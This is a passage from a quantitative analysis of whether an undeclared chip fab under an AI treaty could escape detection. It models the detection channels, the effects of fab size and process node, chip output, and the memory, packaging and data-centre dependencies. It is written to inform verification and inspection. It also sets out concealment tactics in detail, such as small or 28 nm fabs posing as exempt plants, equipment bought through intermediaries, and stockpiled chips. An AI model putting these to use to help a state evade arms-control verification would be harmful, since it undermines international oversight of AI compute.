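In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had secretly built a prototype EUV scanner. Although the project produced a machine rather than a fab, it had to hide many of the same things, including specialised parts, expert staff and a large building. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* reproduces the opening of the Reuters article, which says that former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025 and it filled nearly a whole factory floor.

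The engineers worked in strict secrecy. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports that they worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. Blaze Media's *Inside China's plan to beat the US at big tech forever*, a commentary that does not name its sources, adds that staff carried false identity cards, slept at the laboratory during the working week and had limited access to phones. It also says about 100 young engineers took machines apart under cameras at their desks. Asia Times says Huawei coordinated companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers, though many of them may not have known about the prototype.

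Reuters attributed its account to people familiar with the project, so human sources exposed it. Reuters published its report 8 to 12 months after the team finished the machine. Blaze Media dates the recruitment of engineers from abroad to 2019, which would mean the effort stayed out of public view for about six years. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about the project earlier.

Applying Grimes's method to those six years gives a p of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ if 3,000 people knew the secret and about 1.2 × 10⁻³ if only 100 did. Both are well above his lowest estimate, despite the precautions. But this is a single case, known only because it was exposed, so it provides almost no evidence of how often such projects leak. One exposure in six years gives a rate of 0.17 a year and a 57% probability of exposure within five years, with a 95% interval of 2% to 99%.

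Equipment purchases do not seem to have exposed the project, although the team needed restricted parts. Blaze Media says the engineers bought old equipment on second-hand markets and obtained Nikon and Canon parts through intermediaries. A register that covered only new scanners would have missed most of these purchases, so it would also need to cover used machines and major components.

Observers disagree about what the team had achieved. According to Asia Times, Reuters described a machine that could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. Reuters' sources said the government's target for chip production was 2028 and thought 2030 more realistic. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, citing Tom's Hardware, calls the machine a nonfunctional collection of scavenged parts. Both accounts agree that it had not produced a chip. People inside a project can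 reveal that it exists and still leave outsiders unsure what it can do. The number of articles adds little confidence, because most repeat Reuters and would share any mistake it made.

For the large example fab, a p between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ gives a 5–40% chance of a public leak within five years if the number of people who know grows from 500 to 2,000. A recruited source might separately reveal the location in 5–20% of cases, though this is a judgement not based on data. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one of them would reveal the fab's location would be 10–52%. They are not fully independent, because guards, cameras and phone restrictions make both less likely, so 10–45% is a more cautious range.

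## How detection falls with smaller output and older process nodes

The estimates for imagery, utilities, purchases and human sources apply to the large 7 nm fab, which is an ordinary size for the industry. Tom's Hardware puts the typical capacity of one phase of a leading-edge fab at about 20,000 wafer starts a month, and SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC's entire capacity at 7 nm and below is 45,000. A state that feared discovery could build a fab a tenth the size of the large one, use older technology, or do both.

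### Water, gases and power

Water use and gas emissions fall roughly in proportion to wafer starts, because each wafer needs about the same rinsing, etching and chamber cleaning in a small fab as in a large one. The small 7 nm fab would therefore take in 480 to 600 cubic metres of water a day, as much as a town of 3,200 to 4,000 people uses. It would emit fluorinated gases equivalent to 2,400 to 3,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

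Electricity use falls more slowly than output. According to the *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, a tool from the European technology think tank interface, the machines that process wafers use around 56% of a fab's energy. The rest goes to building services, which depend more on the size of the cleanroom than on the number of wafers. If a fab with a tenth of the output needs a fifth of the cleanroom space, its power use is 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.2, or about 14% of the large fab's. That is 4 to 8 MW, compared with 3 to 6 MW if power fell in proportion to output.

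### Machines, floor area and staff

The cleanroom assumption follows from the number of machines. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, reports that processing wafers takes more than 50 types of equipment and over 1,000 steps. Garcia Bardon (2020), a researcher at imec, puts the maximum at 1,500 steps. A fab needs at least one machine of each type, however few wafers it processes. A careful operator would want two of each, because with only one, a breakdown could stop the whole line.

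If machines cost $8 million on average, the $4 billion of equipment assumed for the large fab amounts to 500 machines. The next table divides these among 50 types using an invented distribution, then scales the numbers down for smaller fabs, with a minimum of two machines of each type.

| Types of machine | 20,000 wafer starts a month | 2,000 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 busiest types | 30 of each | 3 of each | 2 of each |
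| 20 types in moderate use | 8 of each | 2 of each | 2 of each |
| 20 least used types | 2 of each | 2 of each | 2 of each |
| All machines | 500 | 110 | 100 |

A fab with a tenth of the output needs 22% of the machines, and one with a hundredth needs 20%. If floor area is proportional to the number of machines, the small fab's main building covers about 0.8 hectares, or 90 metres on each side, compared with 4 hectares for the large one. A satellite with half-metre pixels would still record it as about 32,000 pixels.

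The same is true of scanners. At the middle-case speed and uptime used earlier, the small 7 nm fab needs 1.4 scanners and the large one needs 14. In practice, the small fab would have one immersion scanner, or two with a spare, and one or two older machines for the coarser layers.

A fab also needs a minimum number of staff. It runs day and night, which takes about five crews. With three people in each of eight work areas on every shift, the crews total 120 people. Two engineers for each type of machine add 100, and managers, planners, guards and building staff might add 80. That makes about 300 people, compared with the 2,000 assumed for the large fab. All of these figures are assumptions, as is the figure of 150 workers who know about the fab during its construction.

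### The smallest practical fab

Research centres already run complete lines well below commercial scale. Garcia Bardon's slides show a 300-millimetre pilot line and a 200-millimetre one at imec's site in Leuven, Belgium. But no pilot line appears to publish a full count of its machines and operators. Imec employs more than 5,000 people, but many of them do research that a production line doesn't need. Rapidus, a Japanese company, announced in July 2025 that it had connected more than 200 machines at its 2 nm pilot line. A 7 nm line needs fewer steps, but judging by Rapidus's count, 110 machines seems closer to the minimum than to a comfortable size.

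A state that builds a fab for fewer than about 2,000 wafer starts a month gives up most of the output and saves almost nothing in money, floor area or staff. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the US Congress, put equipment at 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. If that share applies and each machine costs $8 million, the large fab would cost $5.0–5.7 billion, the small one $1.1–1.3 billion, and one with 200 wafer starts a month $1.0–1.1 billion.

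Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a data centre becomes much harder to find as it shrinks, but a fab differs in this respect. An owner can shrink a data centre to a single cabinet of servers or divide it among ordinary offices, but a 7 nm fab can't fit in one room because its 50 types of machine have to work on the same wafers in a very clean space.

### How 28 nm differs from 7 nm

Newer chips need more steps per wafer. imec explains that lithography went from one exposure per pattern to two, three or four for the densest patterns, until some chip makers replaced these with a single EUV exposure. The earlier estimates used 60 exposures for a 7 nm wafer, and 40 is a reasonable assumption at 28 nm. By the formula, the small 28 nm fab then needs 0.9 scanners. If a 7 nm process without EUV took 80 exposures, the small 7 nm fab would need 1.8. Rounded up, the two fabs differ by only one scanner.

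Published models agree that a 28 nm wafer uses about half to two-thirds of the resources of a 7 nm wafer. imec calculated that from 28 nm to 2 nm, electricity per wafer rises by a factor of 3.46, ultrapure water by 2.3 and greenhouse gases by 2.5. Its text gives no total for 7 nm, so the ratios in the table assume steady growth over the seven generations after 28 nm (20, 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm), of which 7 nm is the fourth.

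| Per wafer | 28 nm as a share of 7 nm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 67% | Assumed (40 and 60) |
| Electricity | 49% | imec, interpolated |
| Electricity | 59% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ultrapure water | 62% | imec, interpolated |
| Process-gas emissions | 59% | imec, interpolated |
| Total manufacturing carbon per unit area | 47% | *CarbonClarity* |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models share data. *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models* (Zhang and colleagues) draws on a tool called ACT. *Architecture Carbon Tool v3* (Lee, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes ACT's latest version, in which two of the three models for logic chips use imec data. imec's figures come partly from machines in its own fab. Lee, Lewis and colleagues say the tool trades accuracy for speed and is unsuitable for work that needs several significant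 figures.

There is good evidence that older process nodes produce lower emissions. Rolin (2025), in a summer-school lecture, showed that the number of process steps rises with each newer node and correlates well with emissions. *ForgetMeNot* (2025), a model of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals in computing, also links smaller nodes to higher emissions from vacuum pumps and plasma coatings. In that model, emissions from wafer thinning depend on wafer area, so some of a fab's emissions hardly change with the node.

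An outsider could not reliably work out a fab's node from its resource use. *CarbonClarity* gives a footprint of 1.18 kg of carbon dioxide per square centimetre at 28 nm, with a standard deviation of 0.38 kg, compared with the earlier figure of 2.52 ± 0.99 kg at 7 nm. If both are normally distributed and independent, a random 28 nm process has about a 10% chance of a larger footprint than a random 7 nm one. An outsider would also need to know the number of wafer starts, which is just as hard to observe.

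For small fabs, the node has even less effect on electricity use. If the small 28 nm fab occupies the same building as the small 7 nm one, its ventilation and chillers use the same power, and only its processing machines use less. Its load is 3 to 7 MW instead of 4 to 8 MW.

| Trace | Large 7 nm | Small 7 nm | Small 28 nm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (MW) | 29–57 | 4–8 | 3–7 | Borrowed from company data and models, then scaled |
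| Mains water (m³ a day) | 4,800–6,000 | 480–600 | 300–370 | Borrowed from TSMC, then scaled |
| Fluorinated gases (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year) | 24,000–34,000 | 2,400–3,400 | 1,400–2,000 | Borrowed from TSMC and models, then scaled |
| Main building (hectares) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Machines | 500 | 110 | 110 | Assumed |
| Immersion scanners | 7 | 1–2 | 1–2 | Calculated from assumed speeds |
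| Staff in operation | 2,000 | 300 | 300 | Assumed |

At 100 kilometres, the small 7 nm fab would raise the concentration of nitrogen trifluoride in the air by about 0.3%, which is too little to measure. One kilometre downwind, under the earlier plume assumptions, the concentration would be about six times normal for the 7 nm fab and about four times normal for the 28 nm fab. Both increases are large enough that air sampling could still be used to check a suspect building.

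### Why older technology gives better cover

A state can obtain machines for an older process from more places. Grunewald and Phenicie report that the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC have advanced substantially in etching, deposition and cleaning. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* describes Chinese companies as increasingly competitive at making mature chips. Used machines are also easier to find for a process that the industry adopted more than a decade ago, and a broker who resells one doesn't have to tell its manufacturer.

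Lithography limits how much an older process node helps a fab avoid detection. A 28 nm process normally needs immersion scanners for its finest layers, and AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from a US think tank, says that ASML ships 90% of them. China is trying to develop its own advanced lithography. American Affairs counts about thirty organisations working on it around Huawei, whose founder wants roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Until one of them sells a reliable immersion scanner, a 28 nm fab depends on the same foreign scanners as a 7 nm fab, though for fewer layers.

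An undeclared fab using an older process would also be harder to detect because many legal fabs use older processes to make chips for cars, appliances and power supplies. A treaty on AI chips would probably exempt some of these fabs from reporting. An undeclared 28 nm fab could pose as an exempt one, and its equipment orders, gases and job advertisements would be fairly consistent with that claim. A visitor could expose it only by identifying the process it runs.

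A 7 nm fab can hide some of its equipment purchases by ordering as if for an older process. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, quoting CSIS, reports that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought equipment that SMIC needed after telling US suppliers they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. Since the same orders can serve either process, a 7 nm fab should be only moderately easier to detect than a 28 nm one.

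### From traces to detection rates

The calculation uses the earlier formula, in which each channel's exponent is its detection rate summed over the five years. Detection here means locating the fab.

For the large fab, the low and high inputs come from the ranges already estimated. The central inputs lie between them:

- Imagery has a rate of 0.08 a year during construction and 0.025 during operation.
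- Electricity has a rate of 0.03 a year, and water and heat 0.02, both during operation only.
- Purchases locate the fab in 16% of cases.
- Each person who knows the secret has a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of leaking it in a year.
- An agency's recruited source reveals the location in 10% of cases.

The earlier 10–45% range for human sources already allowed for some overlap between leaks and recruitment. This calculation treats them separately and accounts for shared causes afterwards.

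Imagery and utility rates fall as the number of look-alikes rises, if analysts can examine only a fixed number of sites. No count of factories by power use is available, so the calculation uses data centres instead. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates imply that there are 23 to 30 times as many data centres above 0.1 MW as above 10 MW, so the number above a given power scales roughly as that power raised to −0.7. If factories follow the same pattern, a sevenfold fall in power, as between the large and small 7 nm fabs, means about four times as many look-alikes, or 200 candidates instead of 50. The calculation therefore divides the imagery and utility rates by four.

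Assuming each order is a separate opportunity for a tip, the chance of detection through purchases falls to a fifth, in line with the number of machines. The chance of detection through inventory checks also falls steeply. If inspectors check 99 scanners at random from a register of 350, they have a 28% chance of noticing that one immersion scanner is missing and a 49% chance if two are missing, compared with 90% if seven are missing.

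Leaks are less likely at a smaller fab because fewer people know about it. The chance of detection through recruited sources stays at 5–20%, because an intelligence agency could recruit someone in the ministry that runs the programme, and even a small fab needs a ministry to run it. Keeping this range unchanged is the most debatable choice in the calculation.

For the small 28 nm fab, the detection rates for imagery and utilities fall by a further 30% because it has better cover, and the rate for purchases halves. Both reductions are assumptions. The rate for human sources stays the same, because what a fab makes doesn't affect whether people know it is illegal.

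### Five-year probabilities for the three fabs

Each cell in the table gives the low, central and high probability in per cent.

| Channel | Large 7 nm | Small 7 nm | Small 28 nm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | 12 / 25 / 46 | 3 / 7 / 14 | 2 / 5 / 10 | Assumed; fall with size borrowed from data centres |
| Utilities (power, water, heat) | 4 / 10 / 26 | 1 / 2 / 7 | 1 / 2 / 5 | Assumed; fall with size borrowed from data centres |
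| Emissions, existing stations | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | Assumed from calculated traces |
| Procurement | 10 / 16 / 25 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 2 / 3 | Borrowed from chip smuggling; fall with size assumed |
| Human sources: leaks | 5 / 15 / 40 | 1 / 3 / 10 | 1 / 3 / 10 | Borrowed from exposed secrets; staff numbers assumed |
| Human sources: recruited | 5 / 10 / 20 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 5 / 10 / 20 | Assumed |
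| **All channels, independent** | **31 / 56 / 85** | **12 / 24 / 46** | **10 / 20 / 40** | |
| **All channels, common cause** | **28 / 46 / 64** | **11 / 22 / 39** | **9 / 19 / 35** | |

None of the detection rates is measured.

The last row assumes that half of all states are careless, with exponents 1.8 times the average, and half are secretive, with exponents a fifth of the average. This common cause lowers the central estimate by ten points for the large fab but by only one or two for the small fabs, because two channels seldom find the same small fab.

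The averages combine careless and secretive states, whose chances of detection differ widely. With central inputs, a careless state's large fab has a 78% chance of detection within five years, and a secretive state's has 15%. For the small 7 nm fab, the figures are 38% and 5%. A government worried about one capable and disciplined rival should use the figures for a secretive state.

Output matters much more than the node in these results. Cutting output tenfold lowers the central estimate from 56% to 24%, and then moving to 28 nm lowers it only to 20%. The effect of the node depends on how good the cover is. If the older process halved the rates for imagery, utilities and procurement again, and also halved the chance of recruiting a source because agencies cared less about older chips, the estimate for the small 28 nm fab would be 12%.

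The central estimates for the fabs fall roughly within the 22–60% range from the nuclear cases. This is only a weak check, because the nuclear figure is for confirming a facility rather than locating one, and both calculations rest partly on judgement.

The chance of early detection is lower than the probabilities in the table. If purchases and recruited sources are spread evenly over the five years, watchers would have a 36% chance of locating the large fab before production starts and a 15% chance for the small 7 nm fab. A state might also finish a small fab in two years instead of three, which would leave the five-year probability at 24% but lower the chance of finding the fab before production starts to 10%.

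### One large fab or ten small ones

Baker and colleagues observe that a verification system is about as good as its weakest part, because a rational violator chooses the route where detection is least likely. They leave aside violators who combine several smaller violations, such as a state that builds ten small 7 nm fabs to reach 20,000 wafer starts a month.

On the central inputs, splitting output among ten small fabs to avoid detection would be a mistake. If each fab independently has a 24% chance of being detected, there is a 93% chance that watchers find at least one. Counting the recruited source in the ministry once for the whole programme, instead of once per fab, lowers that to 83%, still far above the 56% for a single large fab. Splitting output also duplicates machines, buildings and staff. The state could keep the other fabs running if the discovered one revealed nothing about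 them, but ten plants under one programme would probably share suppliers and managers, who could lead watchers to the rest.

A state reduces its chance of detection by accepting less output. The best choice among these examples is one small fab. Cutting output below about 2,000 wafer starts a month doesn't reduce the chance further, because the fab still needs the same number of machines and staff.

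### Removing one channel at a time

The next table shows the central five-year probability after removing each channel, with the others independent.

| Channel removed | Large 7 nm | Small 7 nm | Small 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Imagery | 42% | 18% | 16% |
| Utilities | 52% | 22% | 19% |
| Emissions | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Procurement | 48% | 21% | 19% |
| Human sources | 43% | 12% | 8% |

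Imagery and human sources matter about equally for the large fab. For both small fabs, human sources matter most by a wide margin. The common cause does not change these rankings, because it multiplies every channel's exponent by the same factor.

Removing emissions changes nothing because the table counts only existing stations, not air samples that inspectors might take near suspect sites.

Changing one input at a time shows where better knowledge would help. For the large fab, moving imagery from its low to its high value raises the total probability of detection from 49% to 68%, and doing the same with leaks raises it from 52% to 69%. For the small 7 nm fab, the chance of recruiting a source has the largest effect, raising the total from 19% to 32%, while imagery raises it from 20% to 29%. The number of machines matters less. If the small fab needed twice as many as assumed, close to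 the number at Rapidus's pilot line, the rate for purchases would double but the total would rise only from 24% to 26%.

An inspectorate could recover some of the detection probability lost to small size by using more analysts. The imagery estimate falls because analysts can study only 5 to 20 of the candidate buildings. Four times as many analysts could study the same share of 200 buildings as the original number could of 50, which would restore the imagery estimate to 25% and raise the total probability for the small 7 nm fab from 24% to 39%.

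### Whether the probability levels off

The probability of detection falls by more than half between 20,000 and 2,000 wafer starts a month, then changes little at lower output. The table extends the central estimate to a 7 nm fab with 200 wafer starts a month, 100 machines and 250 staff. The last column tests the assumption about recruited sources by making their chance of success proportional to the number of people involved.

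| Wafer starts a month | Recruitment unaffected by size | Recruitment falls with staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 24% | 17% |
| 200 | 23% | 16% |

The probability of detection levels off in both columns, so the levelling does not depend on human sources. It happens mainly because a fab needs a minimum number of machines, and therefore a minimum building size, electrical load and workforce. Recruiting human sources raises the level at which the probability settles, by about seven percentage points at 2,000 wafer starts if they are as likely to reach a small programme as a large one.

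The claim that human sources dominate for small fabs is less certain. They supply about half of the small 7 nm fab's exponent at the low, central and high inputs. If recruitment of sources is assumed to fall with staff numbers, their share drops to 28% and imagery becomes the largest channel, at 39%. The claim therefore depends on whether agencies usually learn of a secret plant from its staff or from the officials and suppliers above them.

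The available evidence favours the officials and suppliers. The first tips about the Libyan and North Korean programmes came through their foreign suppliers, and both programmes were much smaller than a chip fab. The Shenzhen EUV prototype became public even though, according to Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*, some of its engineers worked in isolated teams. But all of these projects were discovered, so they don't show how often such projects stay secret.

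The plateau is also an average over careless and secretive states. For a secretive state, the probability of detection within five years is about 5%, whether the fab starts 2,000 or 200 wafers a month.

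## Whether production that matters for AI could go undetected

On the central estimates, a small undeclared fab has about a three-in-four chance of going undetected for five years. The damage to an agreement would depend on how much computing power the fab adds in that time and whether its owner can use the chips without exposing another part of the programme.

### From wafers to computing power

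As a first estimate, if each wafer yields 30 good large chips, each equivalent to an H100 and drawing 0.7 kilowatts, the small 7 nm fab would make 720,000 chips a year. Together, a year's chips would draw about 500 MW. The fab itself draws less than 2% of that.

These inputs are too generous for a state under export controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip is the best guide to what such a state can make at 7 nm. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that it performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C contains two processor chips, so each is worth 0.3 H100-equivalents. About 80 chips of that size fit on a wafer. Analysts disagree widely about yields on Chinese 7 nm lines, so the calculation uses yields of 20%, 50% and 80% after packaging losses.

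H100-equivalents per wafer = chips that fit × yield × performance per chip

At a 50% yield, a 7 nm wafer provides 80 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12 H100-equivalents, which is 40% of the first estimate.

Nobody sells a modern AI training chip made at 28 nm, so its performance has to be estimated by comparison. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, its 7 nm A100 has about five times as many transistors per square millimetre as Nvidia's last large 28 nm chips. If speed falls in the same proportion, a 28 nm chip the size of Huawei's would equal 0.06 H100s. A mature process should have a higher yield, which would offset some of the loss by producing more working chips per wafer.

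Where a cell has three values, they are the low, central and high cases. The last two rows use the central case.

| | 7 nm | 28 nm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that fit on a wafer | 80 | 80 | Calculated from chip size |
| Yield, including packaging losses | 20 / 50 / 80% | 60 / 80 / 90% | Assumed |
| H100-equivalents per good chip | 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.06 / 0.075 | 7 nm borrowed from the 910C; 28 nm assumed |
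| H100-equivalents per wafer | 4.8 / 12 / 19 | 1.4 / 3.8 / 5.4 | Calculated |
| Wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents | 8,300 | 26,000 | Calculated |
| Power to run them | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | Borrowed from H100 systems, then adjusted |

The older process needs about three times as many wafers for the same computing power. Its transistors also use more energy for each operation, so the table assumes that the chips need about four times as much electricity. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower figure, equivalent to 100 MW. If a Huawei 910C and its share of the equipment draw 1.5 kW, the same as an H100, 100,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips need 250 MW.

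Making the chips takes little electricity compared with running them. At the earlier figures of 1,070 to 2,080 kWh per wafer, 8,300 wafers at 7 nm need 9 to 17 GWh. The finished chips would use that much in a day and a half to three days.

| Example fab | H100-equivalents per year at full load (low / central / high) | Power to run one year's chips, central | Power of the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 7 nm | 1.2 million / 2.9 million / 4.6 million | 7,200 MW | 29–57 MW |
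| Small 7 nm | 115,000 / 288,000 / 461,000 | 720 MW | 4–8 MW |
| Small 28 nm | 35,000 / 92,000 / 130,000 | 920 MW | 3–7 MW |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, roughly a third of its total, which implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025. The large hidden fab would make more than 2 million H100-equivalents in one year, and the small 7 nm fab would make about a seventh of China's total. China already produces AI chips openly on the scale of the small fab, which would start 24,000 wafers a year. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC has run tens of thousands of wafers of Huawei's main AI chip on processes of about 7 and 6 nm.

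Counting these chips in H100-equivalents overstates their usefulness for training, because chips that train a model together must also exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, Nvidia's links are over ten times faster than the standard connection used with the 910C, and Huawei's own replacement for it reaches less than half of Nvidia's speed. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would probably train a large model more slowly than 100,000 real H100s. The slowdown should be smaller for running finished models.

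### How much computing the draft agreements forbid

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict cap on the computing that may go into one training run. The cap is 10^24 operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in another proposal, and 10^27 in the other two. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it would complete about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.

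The next table gives central estimates of how long each fab would take to make enough chips to reach a cap within 90 days. The estimates assume that a new fab runs at half load in its first year.

| Cap on one training run | H100-equivalents needed | Large 7 nm | Small 7 nm | Small 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 320 | 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 1 day | 8 days | 25 days |
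| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | 3 months | 19 months | 4 years |

Under the strictest cap, even a hidden 28 nm fab would produce enough chips to break the agreement, if it worked at all. But a state that wanted only 320 chips would have no reason to build a fab, since keeping back existing chips would be far cheaper. A fab makes sense for a state that wants hundreds of thousands of chips or a lasting supply. The totals tested below are 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the training run that Teague and colleagues analyse, and 500,000, which the AI Futures Project assumes for the secret project in its main scenario.

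### Output before discovery

If watchers find a hidden fab at a constant rate λ, the expected number of years it produces before they find it is

Y = (e^(−λB) − e^(−λT)) / λ

where B is the number of years it takes to build and T is the length of the watch. With a rate of 0.3 a year, two years of construction and a five-year watch, Y is about 1.1 years, compared with three years if nobody is looking. The average conceals very different outcomes. Watchers find 45% of such fabs before they open, while 22% produce for all three years. That second group accounts for about 60% of the expected output.

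The example fabs take three years to build, and their detection rates differ. The next table uses the central estimates from the previous section and treats the detection channels as independent. It measures output in years at full load, so two years of production with a slow start count as 1.5.

| Example fab | Chance of location before production | Expected output before discovery, in years at full load | Expected H100-equivalents before discovery (low / central / high) | Chance of making 100,000 before discovery |
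|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 7 nm | 36% | 0.8 | 0.9 / 2.2 / 3.6 million | 63% |
| Small 7 nm | 15% | 1.2 | 140,000 / 340,000 / 550,000 | 82% |
| Small 28 nm | 12% | 1.2 | 43,000 / 115,000 / 160,000 | 82% |

The large fab is the easiest to find but would still do the most damage on average, because it produces chips so quickly. It would pass 100,000 H100-equivalents within a month of opening and 500,000 in about four months, with a 60% chance of reaching 500,000 undetected. Measuring detection only by the share of fabs found would give too little weight to the large ones.

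The small 7 nm fab passes 100,000 after about eight months of production. It gets there within the five years even with a 20% yield, so this result doesn't depend on yield, the most uncertain input. Reaching 500,000 does, because the fab has made only 432,000 by the end of the five years at the central yield, but would pass 500,000 after 19 months of production at an 80% yield.

The small 28 nm fab needs about 19 months to reach 100,000, and in the low case it reaches only 52,000 by the end of the watch. A 28 nm fab is therefore a marginal threat on this scale, and whether it can contribute at all depends on how skilled its chip designers are.

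A wafer spends about three months in a 7 nm fab, and packaging and installing the chips takes more time. If these steps add six months, the small 7 nm fab's 100,000th H100-equivalent starts operating 14 months after the fab opens. With this delay, the chance that watchers have already located the fab rises only from 18% to about 20%.

A longer agreement gives a small fab much more time to produce chips. Suppose an agreement lasts 15 years, the small 7 nm fab opens in the fourth year, and its detection rate stays at about 0.056 a year. Watchers would then have a 57% chance of locating it before the agreement ended, but its expected output before discovery would be around seven years' production, or 2 million H100-equivalents. A five-year detection probability therefore understates the harm of slow detection.

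### Memory and packaging

A hidden programme would need high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside an AI processor. The three companies that make it would have to supply the programme knowingly or fail to notice where their product went. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to be able to make millions of AI chips in a year, but forecast that the supply of this memory would limit Huawei's output the year after.

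If each package holds eight stacks of eight memory chips, and each memory wafer yields 350 good chips, the small 7 nm fab's 480,000 packages a year would need about 31 million memory chips. That is 88,000 memory wafers a year, or 7,300 a month, so the hidden memory plant would have to be more than three times the size of the hidden processor fab. Matching the large 7 nm fab would take 73,000 memory wafers a month. The chip counts and yield are assumptions, but even with half the memory in each package, the memory plant would still be larger than the processor fab.

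A stockpile of memory could replace the plant for a time. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes how Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect and obtained more than two million processor chips through shell companies. But even the small fab would use 3.8 million stacks a year, which would quickly exhaust a large stockpile. An inspectorate could therefore learn a lot by counting memory stacks from the start of an agreement and asking makers how many they had sold before it.

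A 28 nm programme might escape this check, which is one of the best ways to detect a fab. Its chips compute about a fifth as fast, which makes the fab less useful to its owner, but they also need only about a fifth of the memory speed. Ordinary graphics memory can supply that, and many companies make it for consumer products.

Packaging is also a bottleneck because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips use and has no rival of comparable scale or yield. A state could build its own packaging plant with older lithography than the processor needs. The plant would look like an electronics factory from above, so evidence of it would more probably come from purchases and staff than from overhead images. Scher and Thiergart rate inspecting chip plants with cameras, employee interviews and stock audits as highly feasible within a year. Extending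 those audits to memory and packaging plants would cover steps that any hidden fab depends on.

### The data centre that runs the chips

The data centre would be the most visible part of the programme. The chips that the small 7 nm fab makes in one year draw about 720 MW, roughly 90 to 180 times as much as the fab itself. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which draws up to 500 MW. A 720 MW data centre needs the output of a sizeable power station and a great deal of cooling equipment.

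The chips could instead be spread across many smaller sites. At 10 MW each, 720 MW would need 72 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that undisguised facilities of about 10 MW are mostly detectable, so each added site would raise the chance that at least one is found. Dispersal also makes training harder because data has to travel between sites. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country's total computing power matters less than whether one laboratory can concentrate enough of it. On that view, scattered chips are less dangerous, though they are also harder to count.

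Deliberate concealment weakens these conclusions. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but say that monitors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 with full confidence. They also note that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Putting the data centre underwater would probably not make it much easier to hide, and Teague and colleagues find an underwater site less likely than one that is underground or disguised as ordinary industry.

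Whether the fab or the data centre is easier to find depends on the scale, because a data centre can be made much smaller than a fab. If 1,000 H100-equivalents were enough for a violation, a data centre holding them would draw 1 to 2.5 MW and could pass for part of an ordinary office block, so the fab would be easier to find. Above about 100,000 H100-equivalents, the data centre is easier to find than a small fab.

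If a state stores the chips and installs them only when it leaves the agreement, monitoring data centres would not reveal them beforehand. Detection would then depend on the fab, the memory supply and human sources. Stored chips lose value as newer ones appear, so this strategy suits a state that plans to leave within a few years.

### The whole programme together

The next table gives the chance that a programme based on the small 7 nm fab makes 100,000 H100-equivalents before watchers locate any part of it. It assumes that the memory plant is as hard to find as the fab, and that watchers find the data centre at a rate of 0.3 a year, starting one year before production.

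| Parts that watchers could find | Chance that they find none |
|---|---|
| Fab | 82% |
| Fab and memory plant | 67% |
| Fab and data centre | 49% |
| Fab, memory plant and data centre | 40% |

Counting the other parts halves the programme's chance of success. The figure in the last row is sensitive to the data centre's detection rate. It becomes 56% if that rate is 0.1 a year and 24% if it is 0.6.

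Secrecy matters as much as any of these rates. If half of all states are careless and half are secretive, as in the earlier calculations, the 40% chance of going undetected in the last row rises to about 51%, the average of 19% for a careless state and 83% for a secretive one. Adding more parts does less to expose a secretive state, because the same secrecy protects all of them.

Finding the data centre would give inspectors chips to examine, though not the fab's location. If the chips came from no declared fab, inspectors would know that an undeclared one existed and could tell from the chips which process it used. They would then have much better reason to search for the fab than a suspicious building would give them.

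### Published estimates of hidden computing power

There appears to be no published estimate of how much a hidden fab could produce. Published estimates of covert computing power cover existing chips that a state keeps back, diverts or smuggles. They are still useful for comparison, as long as they are not treated as estimates of new production.

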